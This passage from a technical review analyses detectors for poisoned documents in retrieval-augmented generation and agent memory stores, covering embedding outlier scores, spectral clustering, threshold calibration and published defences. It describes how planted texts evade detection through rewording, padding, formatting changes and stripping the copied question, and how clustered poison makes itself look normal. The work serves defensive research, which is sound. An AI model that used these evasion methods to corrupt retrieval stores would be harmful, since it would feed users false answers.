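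Retrievers that use cosine similarity penalise a perpendicular shift because it changes the vector's direction. A shift as long as the question's embedding puts the document at 45 degrees to the question. Clean passages under Contriever are typically at 70 degrees, and the shift would have to be about 2.7 times as long as the question's embedding to match them. Under MedCPT, 0.9 to 1.3 times would be enough.

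Contriever should then be the easier target, but on BioASQ, attacks worked only about 60% of the time with Contriever, compared with 81% to 99% with MedCPT. Orthogonal augmentation explains why the attack can work, but it does not predict which retriever is most vulnerable. The averages may also hide questions for which a genuine passage is unusually close.

### A detector built from clean anchors

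Xian and colleagues argue that clean documents are roughly perpendicular to the question, that planted ones stay near it, and that planted documents are therefore roughly perpendicular to clean ones. The argument is loose, since 41 degrees is far from perpendicular and the detector also works with MedCPT. It would be enough for planted documents to differ from clean ones in directions where the clean ones vary little, as A does in the two-dimensional example. Mahalanobis distance gives such directions the most weight. The detector works as follows:

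1. The operator chooses the questions to protect and collects clean documents relevant to them, the anchor set.
2. The retriever's encoder embeds the anchors, and the operator computes their mean μ and covariance S.
3. The operator replaces S with a more stable matrix, Σ_β = (1 − β) S + β (Tr(S)/d) I.
4. Each anchor x gets the score s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ_β⁻¹ (x − μ), the square of a Mahalanobis distance. The 95th percentile of these scores becomes the threshold.
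5. Each new document gets the same score before it enters the store, and the operator rejects it if the score is above the threshold.

Step 3 is called shrinkage. In the formula, d is the number of dimensions, Tr(S) is the sum of their variances, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Tr(S)/d is the average variance per dimension. A Contriever embedding has 768 dimensions, so S has 295,296 distinct entries to estimate. With 500 anchors, S would have zero variance in at least 269 directions, so it could not be inverted. Shrinkage moves the variance in every direction towards the average, so none is zero and the resulting matrix can be inverted.

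The amount of shrinkage, β, lies between 0 and 1. In the two-dimensional example, β = 0.2 changes the variances from 9.5 and 0.5 to 8.6 and 1.4. A's distance falls from 4.35 to 2.73, and B's rises from 1.62 to 1.70. At β = 1, both variances would be 5, and the score would rank documents by their distance from the centroid, with B above A. The researchers choose β by cross-validation, testing candidate values on data left out of the estimate. The detector caught 99% of planted documents with β between 0.001 and 0.01, and 95% to 98% with β = 0.2. The reported standard errors are as high as 0.08, so the decline could be noise.

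Detection rates exceeded 98% in almost all of the medical set-ups. The embedding norm detected fewer than half of the planted documents with SPECTER and MedCPT but over 95% with Contriever. Xian and colleagues attribute this to Contriever giving longer documents larger norms, as the planted documents differed in length from the clean ones. A norm threshold would probably fail on planted text of ordinary length. The Mahalanobis score may partly reflect the same difference, since it used the same vectors, and the experiments don't separate the effects of length and content.

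Xian and colleagues also applied the detector to PoisonedRAG's texts and filtered out more than 95% of them. This result is more relevant to false answers, because PoisonedRAG's texts address the question they target. But they report it in a single sentence and don't say which questions or retriever they used.

These percentages are all true positive rates. The threshold is set to flag about 5% of the anchors, and Xian and colleagues report no false positive rate for other clean documents. If the two million PubMed abstracts scored like the anchors, the detector would reject about 100,000 of them. The real number could well be higher, since the anchors were used to compute the mean and covariance, which lowers their scores, and the other abstracts cover many subjects that the protected questions don't.

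*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025), which proposes a detector based on word probabilities, warns that a detector that uses only embeddings may confuse planted documents with relevant clean ones because both lie near the query. To illustrate this, it plots the top five clean and planted documents for 100 queries along the two directions in which the embeddings vary most. Such a plot can't rule out the separation that Xian and colleagues found, because Mahalanobis distance gives most weight to the directions in which the reference set varies least. Similarly, keeping only the horizontal axis of the two-dimensional example would put A in the middle of the right-hand group.

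### Planted texts that are one another's neighbours

Distance scores need a clean reference set, and an operator who computes them from the store or the retrieved documents may not have one. Suppose an attacker plants five texts at A's position, and the operator computes the scores from these five and the eight clean documents. With k = 2, each planted text has a kNN distance of 0, because its nearest neighbours are other planted texts. Its Mahalanobis distance falls from 4.35 to 1.19, well within the normal range, because the planted texts have moved the mean towards themselves and stretched the covariance. Setting k to 5 or more would help the kNN score, since there are only four other planted texts at the same position, but the operator doesn't know how many were planted.

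The documents planted in real attacks do form such groups. *GuardRAG* (2026), which proposes a defence that runs after retrieval, examined 900 cases across three attacks and three datasets. Each case was one query with its retrieved documents. In 896 cases, the planted documents were closer to one another than to the benign ones. In 862, a clustering algorithm put all the planted documents in a single cluster. *GRADA* (2025), a method for reranking retrieved documents, relies on the related observation that adversarial documents resemble the query but only weakly resemble the benign documents retrieved with them.

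A similarity graph represents both patterns. Each retrieved document is a node, and each link is weighted by the similarity between the two documents it joins. Spectral analysis looks for weakly connected groups using the eigenvectors of a matrix built from these weights (vectors that the matrix scales without turning). A common choice is the Laplacian, L = D − W, where W holds the similarities between different documents and D is a diagonal matrix of each document's total similarity to the others.

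Suppose three clean documents have a similarity of 0.5 to one another, two planted ones have a similarity of 0.9, and every clean–planted pair has a similarity of 0.2. The smallest eigenvalue of L is always 0, and its eigenvector gives every document the same value. The next smallest is 1.0, and its eigenvector, (2, 2, 2, −3, −3), separates the clean documents from the planted ones. The signs don't show which group is planted. The tighter group is more suspicious, but several websites that carry the same agency report would also form a tight group. *GuardRAG* removes duplicates before it looks for clusters.

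A 2026 master's thesis at South Dakota State University compared spectral analysis of this graph with a local Mahalanobis distance, computed from neighbouring documents. It tested both methods against PoisonedRAG and PoisonCraft, an attack that optimises its planted text, using Contriever as the retriever and questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Spectral analysis did best against PoisonedRAG, with an AUROC of 0.798 on Natural Questions, few false positives and the largest reduction in attack success, while the local Mahalanobis distance did best against PoisonCraft, with AUROCs of 0.879 on Natural Questions and 0.801 on HotpotQA.

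This division makes sense if PoisonedRAG's several texts per question make one another look normal to a distance score but form a visible group in the graph, while PoisonCraft's optimised texts stand out individually. An AUROC of 0.80 is still modest, though it isn't directly comparable with Xian and colleagues' 95% filtering rate. They had a clean anchor set and measured detection at one threshold, whereas the thesis scored only documents that the retriever had already selected.

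The thesis also reproduced *EcoSafeRAG* (2025), a defence that works on the text. It splits documents into sentences and uses bait texts to help examine how varied the context around a candidate sentence is, without relying on the language model's internal knowledge. On the same retrieved documents, the embedding-based detectors raised fewer false alarms than EcoSafeRAG. That is useful to an operator who needs to keep good documents, but it doesn't show that the detectors catch more poison.

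Outlier detection can also serve as a fast filter before a slower check. Källman and Sjödahl (2026), in *Vectorising Tabular Data for RAG and Vector Database Validation*, tried this on Swedish public-sector documents with planted hate speech and prompt injections (instructions hidden in a document). They used HDBSCAN, a clustering method that leaves points in sparse regions unassigned, and Isolation Forest, which flags points that a few random splits of the data can isolate. Combining these filters with classifiers trained for the two attacks took less time than running the classifiers on every document, but detected less. Even the full scan reached an F1 of only 0.592 for prompt injections in government documents.

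## Why does the signal weaken when poisoned text matches the query's topic?

An OOD score measures how typical a text is of a reference set, not whether the text is true. "Tim Cook is the CEO of OpenAI" is as ordinary a sentence as the correct one. Zou and colleagues had a language model write their planted texts, and *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a study of a layered defence, describes the results as fluent, well-formed passages whose only defect is that they are false. Perplexity tends to be lower for such texts than for genuine ones, probably because text written by one language model is more predictable to another than human writing is. *TriShieldRAG* cites perplexity AUROCs of 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS MARCO, two collections of real search questions, from the original PoisonedRAG study.

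A planted text must be close to the query to be retrieved, but genuine relevant documents are close to it too. Closeness therefore distinguishes a planted text from the irrelevant documents that make up nearly all of a large store, but not from the relevant ones. The more the planted text also resembles the relevant documents in length and style, the harder it is to detect with any other score.

### When the two distributions merge

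Let p₀(s) be the probability density of a score s among clean documents and p₁(s) its density among planted ones. The likelihood ratio

Λ(s) = p₁(s) / p₀(s)

measures how strongly a score of s points to a planted document. A ratio of 10 makes the odds that the document is planted ten times higher than before, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no test on s catches more planted documents at a given false positive rate than one that flags the highest values of Λ. As the two distributions merge, Λ approaches 1 for every score. A detector that flags 5% of the clean documents then catches about 5% of the planted ones, wherever the operator sets the threshold.

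An invented example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose the similarity scores of clean and planted documents both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation σ of 0.08, and the planted documents score higher by Δ on average. The difference between a random planted score and a random clean one is then also normal, with mean Δ and standard deviation σ√2, so

AUROC = Φ(Δ / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A gap of 0.33, the difference between cosines of 0.78 and 0.45 in the earlier energy example, gives 0.33/0.113 = 2.92 and an AUROC of 0.998. A gap of 0.05 gives 0.44 and an AUROC of 0.67.

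| Gap Δ | AUROC | Λ at the average planted score | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.998 | about 5,000 | 99% | 96% |
| 0.20 | 0.961 | 23 | 80% | 57% |
| 0.10 | 0.812 | 2.2 | 35% | 14% |
| 0.05 | 0.671 | 1.2 | 15% | 4% |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 | 5% | 1% |

The detector has an AUROC of 0.67, and at a false positive rate of 1% it would miss 96% of the planted documents.

Gowda uses the same Gaussian model to prove that more clean calibration data can bring a threshold closer to the best one but can't remove the errors caused by overlap between the scores of clean and planted documents. By Gowda's conversion, the detector's AUROC of 0.914 against MINJA corresponds to a gap of 1.93 standard deviations between the two mean scores. Even the best threshold would then misclassify about 17% of documents if clean and planted ones were equally common.

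The example leaves out two ways some signal can remain. First, planted scores may vary less than clean ones because a single method produced them. If both groups had the same mean but the planted scores had half the spread, a narrow band around the mean that held 5% of the clean scores would hold 10% of the planted ones, which is better than chance but hardly useful. Second, and more importantly, documents that overlap on one score may differ on another. For example, two documents at the same distance from a query may lie on opposite sides of it, and a Mahalanobis distance may separate them. Embedding scores will all fail only if clean and planted documents overlap in the full embedding space.

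### What gradient coupling guarantees

Gowda presents the retrieval requirement as an advantage for the defender, and bases the MEMSAD detector on it. Write R(e) for the cosine between a document's embedding e and the closest query in the log, q*. Let the detector's score be D = g(R), where g is any smooth function that increases with R. By the chain rule,

∇D = g′(R) ∇R

and since g′ is positive, the two gradients point in the same direction. Any small movement of the embedding that lowers the detector's score therefore also lowers the document's similarity to the query. If a planted document has a cosine of 0.78 with the query, rotating its embedding 10 degrees further away reduces the cosine to 0.66. The detector becomes less suspicious, but the document also drops in the ranking. This is the gradient-coupling theorem.

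The theorem's converse concerns detectors whose scores don't rise steadily with R, such as those that measure distance from the corpus. For any such detector, Gowda shows that some continuous path leads to a position with higher similarity and a lower alarm score. But Gowda chooses the two thresholds to suit the path, and doesn't show that any real text has an embedding at its end. The converse is therefore not evidence that attackers can evade a particular Mahalanobis detector in practice.

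The main theorem compares a planted document with the same document in another position, not with clean documents. Moving the planted document away from the query prevents its retrieval only if it drops out of the top k. A genuine passage with a cosine of 0.78 gets the same D as a planted one with that cosine. On a well-covered subject, the planted text needs only to beat the k-th best genuine passage, which may itself be very close to the query. The theorem links detection to retrieval, but the detector also needs clean documents to lie farther from the query than planted ones, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

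The exact result also applies only to a score built from the highest cosine. For the version of MEMSAD that averages the highest and mean cosines, Gowda claims that any small movement that lowers the combined score also lowers the highest cosine, provided that the two components don't pull too strongly against each other. But the proof shows only that the gradients of the combined score and the highest cosine form an acute angle, which means that lowering one tends to lower the other but doesn't always. For example, if the gradient were (1, 0) for the highest cosine and (1, 1) for the combined score, the two would be 45 degrees apart, yet a small step in the direction (0.5, −1) would lower the combined score and raise the highest cosine.

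### The certified margin

Gowda also states a condition under which MEMSAD is certain to catch a planted document. Let s_adv be the document's cosine with the target query and s̄ the highest cosine that any clean reference document has with that query. The detector catches the planted document if the gap Δs = s_adv − s̄ satisfies

Δs > κσ̂ + η

Here σ̂ is the standard deviation of the clean documents' scores, and κ, usually 2, is the number of standard deviations between their mean and the alarm threshold. The last term, η, bounds the error from setting the threshold with few clean documents. For the 50 clean entries in the main experiments, Gowda gives η as 0.044.

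Gowda reports a gap of 0.13 for MINJA, which is right at the limit implied by the formula for η. The formula implies a σ̂ of about 0.043, so κσ̂ alone is 0.087 and the full required gap is about 0.13, not the 0.08 that Gowda states.

The proof arrives at a different condition. For the highest-cosine score it derives Δs > 2η, or 0.088 with these numbers. For the combined score it derives

Δs > η_mean + 4η

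where η_mean covers the amount by which the planted document's average cosine with the log falls short of s̄. In a varied log this can be large. If the planted document averages 0.15 over all logged queries and the best clean document reaches 0.45 on the target query, η_mean is at least 0.30, and the gap would have to exceed 0.48. Gowda says that the stated condition absorbs this slack into κσ̂, but doesn't derive it. The published condition is therefore easier to meet than the one the proof supports.

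Even 2η depends on the proof's assumption that s̄ is at or above the alarm threshold, give or take η. This assumption can fail because s̄ refers to one query, whereas the threshold comes from each clean document's similarity to its closest logged query. Suppose the threshold is 0.47 and the target is a rare question on which no clean document scores above 0.20. A planted document with a cosine of 0.40 ranks first and has a gap of 0.20, more than either 0.088 or 0.13, but it doesn't set off the alarm.

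Topic-matched poison is harder to separate from genuine text because a good genuine passage raises s̄. If that passage has a cosine of 0.75 with the query and the planted text has 0.78, the gap of 0.03 is too small to satisfy any version of the condition. The detector may still flag the planted text, but it would probably flag the genuine passage too.

Gowda also found that rewording planted entries without changing their meaning let most of them evade the detector while barely affecting their retrieval. This doesn't contradict the coupling theorem, because the theorem covers continuous movements of an embedding and changing words makes it jump. The result is harder to reconcile with the certificate. Gowda states that the certificate's condition still held for the reworded MINJA entries and that 80% of them escaped, but another table in the paper gives 80% as the share the detector caught.

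### How closely did the tested texts match the topic?

Xian and colleagues report high detection rates mostly for texts that don't match the query's topic. They state that none of their target texts was closely aligned in meaning with the queries. A poisoned document with such a text is close to the query because of its first half, but its second half makes it unlike a textbook passage.

How far a planted document stands out also depends on the encoder. A planted document at 45 degrees to the question has a cosine of 0.71 with it. Based on the angles measured for genuine passages, that is at least 0.35 above the genuine average under Contriever, but under MedCPT it would be between 0.11 above and 0.05 below. A score based only on closeness to the question should therefore do much worse with MedCPT. The Mahalanobis detector worked with both encoders, which supports the point that planted and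 genuine documents can overlap in one direction without overlapping in all of them.

The same detector succeeded against PoisonedRAG's texts, which address the target question, and this is the best evidence against a sweeping version of the overlap argument. However, those texts open with a copy of the question, which few genuine passages do, so the detector may have responded to their form rather than their topic.

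The planted entries in Gowda's experiments are also easy for a language model to recognise. GPT-4o-mini made no mistakes when classifying 20 planted and 50 clean entries per attack as legitimate or malicious, which Gowda attributes to explicit command-style language in the planted entries. MEMSAD's AUROC of 0.816 against InjecMEM therefore does not measure how well it detects poison that reads like an ordinary record, and subtler text could well evade both methods more often.

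#### Stores devoted to one subject

If a store covers a single subject, most clean documents lie fairly close to most queries. This should make poisoning harder, because the planted text has more competitors for retrieval, but it should also make detection harder, because the similarity gap shrinks. Gowda's results on such stores seem to contradict the first prediction. In a store of 1,000 invented entries, such as reminders, calendar events and preferences, the retriever returned a MINJA entry for 14% of the target queries. In a second store, which included Wikipedia passages and was tested with 50 factual questions from Natural Questions, the figure was 58%. Gowda concludes that uniform stores are more exposed because they contain fewer off-topic entries to dilute the attack.

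This explanation is doubtful. Only 82 of the 1,000 entries in the second store were Wikipedia passages, and the rest were invented filler on other topics, so the store was far from uniform. Off-topic entries wouldn't rank among the top five results anyway. The rise may simply reflect how few entries answered the factual questions well. The 14% baseline is also unstable, since Gowda reports 60% for a store of 500 invented entries and the sharp fall appears only at 1,000. InjecMEM's rate instead fell from 7% to zero because its templates didn't suit factual questions. All these figures measure retrieval. Gowda gives no detection rate for MINJA on the second store, so the expected loss of detection in a uniform store remains untested.

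#### The blind spot in TriShieldRAG

Mohanty and colleagues built a defence that screens documents before storage, re-ranks those the retriever returns, and has three language models from different companies vote on the answer. On the full Natural Questions corpus, it cut the success rate of attacks using PoisonedRAG's original texts from 79% to 1%. After a formatting change that did not alter the poison itself, all 500 tested documents passed the first screen. The attack then succeeded 62% of the time with the defence and 56% without it.

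This failure doesn't test embedding scores, because the one in the first screen was probably inactive. The screen combines a measure of repetitive wording, a check for surface patterns and an embedding-based outlier term, which is 1 minus the document's cosine similarity to the centre of the corpus. Mohanty and colleagues report that the formatting change lowered the combined score from 0.500 to 0.000. Under their formula, this is possible only if the outlier term was zero, its default value when the screen has no embeddings. If the outlier term had been active, it would have blocked every document whose cosine similarity to the centre was below about 0.29, whether clean or planted.

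The re-ranker's consistency score measures how many of a document's words also appear in the other retrieved documents. Planted documents began to outscore clean ones at 21% of the retrieved set on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO, although Mohanty and colleagues had expected clean documents to score higher as long as they were in the majority. With five retrieved documents, two planted ones are enough on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Texts that support the same false claim share a lot of vocabulary, so they soon become the typical documents and the genuine passages become the outliers. The threshold was higher on MS MARCO because its clean web snippets also share a lot of standard wording.

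The re-ranker's trust score even drew partly on source labels that marked the planted documents as poisoned. An operator wouldn't have those labels, and Mohanty and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic. The vote didn't stop the attack because all three models read the same documents. Their agreement reached 0.96 while attack success approached 99%. Like an OOD score, the models' agreement measured how well the documents fitted together, not whether they were true.

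#### Poison that reads naturally

In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) planted documents written as natural, on-topic prose, without access to the target system or its users' queries. When a document targeted a single fact, the retriever ranked it in the top five for 76% to 100% of test questions, depending on the collection. When one document had to cover many facts, the rate was about 40% for biomedical and financial texts and 90% for news events. A planted document can therefore read naturally and still be retrieved, but its single embedding can't be close to every question on a subject.

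The evidence that the new documents are stealthy is weaker. A language model ranked the documents from seven attack methods by fluency and coherence, with 7 as the best rank. On single biomedical facts, the PoisonedRAG texts averaged 5.79 and the new ones 5.64, even though the PoisonedRAG texts begin with a copy of the question. A detector could use that copied question, but it evidently had little effect on the ranking. The ranking also compares attacks only with one another, so it can't support the claim that the new documents are "indistinguishable from benign content". An OOD test would need to score them alongside genuine documents on the same subject.

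### A near-OOD problem

An input is near-OOD if it closely resembles the normal data and far-OOD if it doesn't. For a dog-breed classifier, an unfamiliar breed is near-OOD and a lorry is far-OOD. Near-OOD inputs are harder to detect, as Shankar and colleagues found with medical questions that sounded as if the guidelines covered them but weren't covered. Poisoned text that matches the query's topic is also near-OOD, and an attacker can choose how closely it resembles the normal data.

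Near-OOD detection is also limited by what a method can learn from normal data alone. If normal and OOD data overlap and nothing restricts where the OOD data lie, no amount of normal data lets a method approach the best possible detector in every case. Suppose clean documents fall equally often into four regions of the embedding space, and the operator can tolerate flagging one region, for a false positive rate of 25%. The attacker's texts all lie in one of the four. Flagging that region would catch every planted text, but the clean documents, however many there are, don't show which region it is. Any fixed choice catches every planted text in one of the four possible cases and none in the other three, so the true positive rate averages 25% across the cases, the same as the false positive rate.

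Examples of the attack would solve this problem by showing which region to flag, unless the planted texts were spread evenly over all four regions. Flagging any one region would then catch 25% of them, and doing better would require a different kind of measurement, either of the wording or of the language model's internal activity.

### Scoring against known attacks

The remedy for the first of these problems is to compare each document with malicious examples as well as clean ones. The energy formula adapts easily. With embeddings a₁ to a_m of clean documents on a subject and b₁ to b_n of known poisoned ones, the operator computes

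C(e) = T log[(1/n) Σⱼ exp(cos(e, bⱼ)/T)] − T log[(1/m) Σᵢ exp(cos(e, aᵢ)/T)]

As in the energy score, each sum acts as a density estimate, so C approximates T times the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Both sets of examples are about the same subject, so the effect of subject matter largely cancels out. Suppose a planted and a genuine document both have a cosine of 0.78 with the query, so closeness to the query can't separate them. With one malicious and one clean example, C is the document's cosine with the malicious example minus its cosine with the clean one. If these are 0.85 and 0.70 for the planted document, its C is 0.15. If they are reversed for the genuine document, its C is −0.15, and the score separates the two.

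The drawback is that the malicious examples have to represent future attacks. The density in the numerator describes past attacks, and a new method may produce texts that lie elsewhere. Shankar and colleagues' networks did badly on kinds of negatives missing from their training data, even though those negatives weren't designed to avoid detection.

Gowda proves a bound on how much a detector can lose in this way. It uses the Wasserstein distance between the old and new attacks' scores, which is the average amount by which the scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ and a Wasserstein distance of ε, the true positive rate changes by at most

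√(ε / (σ√(π/2)))

apart from a term for calibration error. A distance of one hundredth of a standard deviation allows a loss of 9 percentage points, and one tenth allows 28. Beyond about 1.25 standard deviations, the bound exceeds 100 points and guarantees nothing. These are worst cases. If all the scores simply moved down together by a tenth of a standard deviation, the loss would be 4 points at most. But an attacker has a reason to look for the bad cases, and the operator can't measure the distance to an attack that hasn't happened yet.

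Attack examples help little if the encoder gives true and false text nearly the same embedding. Mohanty and colleagues describe RAGShield, a defence against insiders who alter figures in official documents, for example by changing a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. In their experiments, a document with one altered number had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the original. A contrastive score based on such embeddings would rate the two versions almost identically, however many altered documents the operator had collected. RAGShield therefore extracts the numbers and checks them against a registry of several sources.

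## Can an alarm threshold be set that works in use?

A detector raises an alarm when a score crosses a threshold, but AUROC measures only how well the scores rank documents. In Gowda's comparison on MINJA, the energy score had the highest AUROC, at 0.969 against 0.914 for MEMSAD. Yet at the thresholds Gowda used, the energy score caught only 20% of the planted entries, while MEMSAD caught 80%.

### A good ranking with a poor alarm

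Part of this reversal may be due to chance. The test apparently used five planted entries per attack, the number Gowda gives for another experiment with the same MEMSAD results. Each entry therefore changes the TPR by 20 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 72% when one of the five entries is detected, and 28% to 99% when four are. A single entry can also change the AUROC by up to 0.2.

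However, a larger test could show the same pattern. If each planted entry outranked exactly 96.9% of the clean ones, the AUROC would be 0.969, but a threshold that flags the top 2% of clean entries would catch none of the planted ones.

The thresholds in the comparison also differed in strictness. Mahalanobis distance caught every MINJA entry, despite an AUROC of only 0.694, because its threshold was loose enough to flag 96.4% of the clean entries too. Gowda doesn't give an FPR for the energy score, so the score's low TPR could reflect a strict threshold. On InjecMEM, where its AUROC was only 0.698, the energy score caught two entries in five, more than on MINJA. A fair comparison would set every detector to the same FPR.

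Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, report both AUROC and performance at a set threshold for ten defences, including a neural network they trained themselves. The network caught every poisoned text in a medical set where those texts were much shorter than the clean documents. When they padded the poisoned texts with incoherent filler to match the clean documents in length, the network's AUROC was still 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the poisoned texts at its existing threshold. With the threshold reset to give a false positive rate of 5%, it would have missed 32.1%. The poisoned texts' scores had fallen below the old threshold but mostly stayed above those of the clean documents.

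Resetting the threshold can't fix a detector that has become worse at ranking poisoned texts above clean ones. RAGuard, a published filter based on perplexity and similarity to the query, missed 19.1% of PoisonedRAG's texts. After Kumar and Sahaym removed the question copied into those texts, it missed 76.3%, or 79.6% with the threshold reset for a 5% false positive rate. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, although the retriever still returned 93% of the altered texts. RAGuard had evidently relied heavily on the copied question.

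Few published evaluations would reveal either problem. Of the 21 that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 don't report the false positive rate at the threshold in use, and only one reports a ranking measure such as AUROC.

### How many alarms are correct?

The Gaussian overlap model from the previous section shows what an AUROC implies at a given threshold. If clean and planted scores have equal spread, the distance between their means, in standard deviations, is

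d = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

An AUROC of 0.969 gives d = 2.64, which means the planted documents' mean score is 2.64 standard deviations above the clean mean. An FPR of 1% requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the clean mean. This is 0.31 below the planted mean, so the detector catches Φ(0.31), or 62%, of the planted documents. An AUROC of 0.698 gives d = 0.73, so the same threshold is 1.59 standard deviations above the planted mean and the detector catches only 6%.

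Suppose a store holds 100,000 documents and 100 of them are poisoned. At a false positive rate of 1%, the better detector flags 62 poisoned documents and 999 clean ones, so about 6% of its alarms are correct.

| FPR | TPR at AUROC 0.969 | Share of alarms that are correct | TPR at AUROC 0.698 | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 1.7% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 62% | 5.9% | 6% | 0.6% |
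| 0.1% | 33% | 25% | 1% | 0.9% |

A stricter threshold makes the alarms more reliable, but at an FPR of 0.1% even the better detector misses two thirds of the poisoned documents. Whether the 6% precision at an FPR of 1% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. A person reviewing the flagged documents would read about 17 for each poisoned one, which may be acceptable. Automatic deletion would remove 1% of the store's clean documents, probably including some that no other document can replace.

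Screening after retrieval doesn't avoid this problem. If one query in 1,000 is a target, a detector that classifies each set of retrieved documents as a whole faces the same ratio of clean to poisoned cases.

### Rules for setting the threshold

MEMSAD flags an entry if its score exceeds the mean score of clean entries by more than κ standard deviations. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, κ = 2 gives a false positive rate (FPR) of 2.3% and κ = 3 gives 0.13%. Without that assumption, κ = 2 guarantees only that the FPR is at most 20%, even if the operator knows the mean and standard deviation exactly.

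In a store of 200 entries, Gowda found that raising κ from 1 to 2 reduced the FPR from 10% to zero, but also reduced the TPR on InjecMEM from 80% to 40%. At κ = 3, the detector caught no InjecMEM entries. The same κ can also produce different FPRs with different encoders. At κ = 2, the FPR was zero with five of the six encoders Gowda tested, but 8.6% to 13.8% with the sixth, BGE-Large.

A percentile rule requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. The operator sets the threshold at, say, the 99th percentile of clean documents' scores, for an intended FPR of 1%. It requires no attack examples, because the FPR depends only on clean documents. *TopoGuard* (2026), which proposes a graph-based defence for RAG, compared this rule with calibration that also used labelled attacks. Across four detectors and two datasets, the share of attacks caught differed by less than 0.07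 percentage points between the two methods.

Setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of clean documents' scores requires plenty of clean data. With 50 documents, the 99th percentile is practically the highest score. That threshold would flag about 2% of new clean documents on average, but one calibration set of 50 in every 20 would give a false positive rate (FPR) above 5.8%. With 500 documents, the FPR would usually fall between 0.3% and 2%.

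Kumar and Sahaym compared intended and measured false positive rates on four collections, using 20 questions per collection for calibration. One of the detectors, DRS, measures how far a document departs from clean documents in the directions where clean documents vary least, much as Mahalanobis distance does.

| Detector | Threshold | Intended FPR | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 99th percentile | 1% | 0.3% |
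| RAGuard | Tails of three tests | 10% | 9.8% |
| DRS | 99th percentile | 1% | 10.3% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Fixed values | None | 24.4% |

DRS raised ten times as many false alarms as intended. Its calibration documents all came from searches on the same 20 questions, so documents on other questions probably differed more from them. An earlier version of the experiment did far worse, flagging between 52% and 99% of clean documents, because Kumar and Sahaym fitted a 384-dimensional model to only 199 documents. TrustRAG's fixed values gave a false positive rate of 1.4% on the medical collection and 66.5% on the financial one, so they don't transfer between subjects.

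If the score is a probability, the operator can also set the threshold by deciding how much worse it is to miss a poisoned document than to block a clean one. If a miss is ρ times as bad, expected harm is lowest when the system blocks every document whose probability of being poisoned is at least 1/(1 + ρ). For ρ = 10, the threshold is about 9%. Kumar and Sahaym tried this rule with their own scorer, and in 12 of 26 test conditions it changed no decisions because the scores were already close to 0 or 1.

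The rule also works only if the probabilities are correct for the store it is used on. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated their scorer on retrieved documents of which 34.3% were poisoned. If the true share were one in 1,000, the prior odds of poisoning would be about 520 times lower, and a document with a reported probability of 90% would have a true probability of about 1.7%, well below the 9% threshold.

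### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a percentile rule with a guarantee for small samples. Suppose an operator has N clean scores and a new clean document arrives. If the N + 1 scores are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any rank. Its chance of exceeding all 30 scores in a calibration set is therefore at most 1/31, or 3.2%, whatever the shape of the distribution. To keep the FPR at or below α, the operator sets the threshold at the k-th smallest clean score, where

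k = ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For N = 30 and α = 5%, k is 30, the highest score. A target of 1% requires at least 99 clean scores.

Random draws from a single source are exchangeable. Exchangeability fails if the store's content changes after calibration, or if the new documents come from a different department. An attacker can also raise the threshold by getting high-scoring texts into the supposedly clean calibration sample. Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets and new documents, so documents on an unusual subject may have a much higher FPR. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so even a detector that assigned scores at random would satisfy it.

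*MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) applies the method to a language model that acts as a judge. For each of four memory entries that an agent has retrieved, the judge gives a probability that the entry is malicious. The highest of the four is the batch's score. With α = 5% and N = 30 clean batches for calibration, the paper's theorem limits the judge's false positive rate to α + 1/(N + 1), or about 8.2%. This limit is slightly looser than the rule above, so the threshold can be an ordinary 95th percentile. If that percentile is taken as the 29th of the 30 scores in ascending order, a new clean batch exceeds it at most 2/31, or about 6.5%, of the time.

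The judge's recall (TPR) varied widely between language models. Llama-3.1-8B caught 64% of the poisoned batches, Qwen2.5-7B 56%, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B only 31%. Mistral-7B gave clean entries probabilities close to 1 as well, so calibration set its threshold at 1.0 and it caught nothing. That threshold would still satisfy the false-alarm guarantee because it never triggers an alarm, but an operator would notice it before any attack.

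*MemShield* therefore puts a metadata detector in front of the judge, and the combination caught 99%. The combined FPR averaged 9.6% over 48 combinations of model, retriever and dataset, and exceeded 10% in 23 of them. The workshop abstract by Deshmukh and Das nevertheless places the results within the 8.2% bound. The higher FPR doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers only the judge and the metadata detector has its own threshold, set at the 95th percentile of clean scores. With Mistral, the combination had an FPR of 6.4%, and all of those false alarms must have come from the metadata detector because the judge flagged nothing. An operator who wants a bound on the whole system would have to add the two error rates or calibrate the combined decision.

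With 30 clean batches per combination, one false alarm changes the measured false positive rate by 3.3 percentage points. Deshmukh and colleagues recommend at least 200 for recalibration.

### Calibration with the wrong queries

MEMSAD's threshold depends on the queries as well as the clean entries, because each entry's score is its similarity to a set of queries. In tests on the MINJA attack, Gowda varied the calibration queries. The false positive rate was 13.8% when all of them came from the right domain, 37.0% when only half did, and 95.4% when they were random. The AUROC was 0.914 in all three cases.

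As a hypothetical example, suppose clean entries score 0.39 on average against the real query log, with a standard deviation of 0.04. With κ = 2, the threshold should be 0.47. The same entries are less similar to random queries, so they might average only 0.24 against them, with the same spread. Calibrating on random queries would then set the threshold at 0.32, and 96% of clean entries would exceed it when scored against the real log. Calibration queries that match the entries too closely would instead set the threshold too high, and the detector would miss more poisoned entries.

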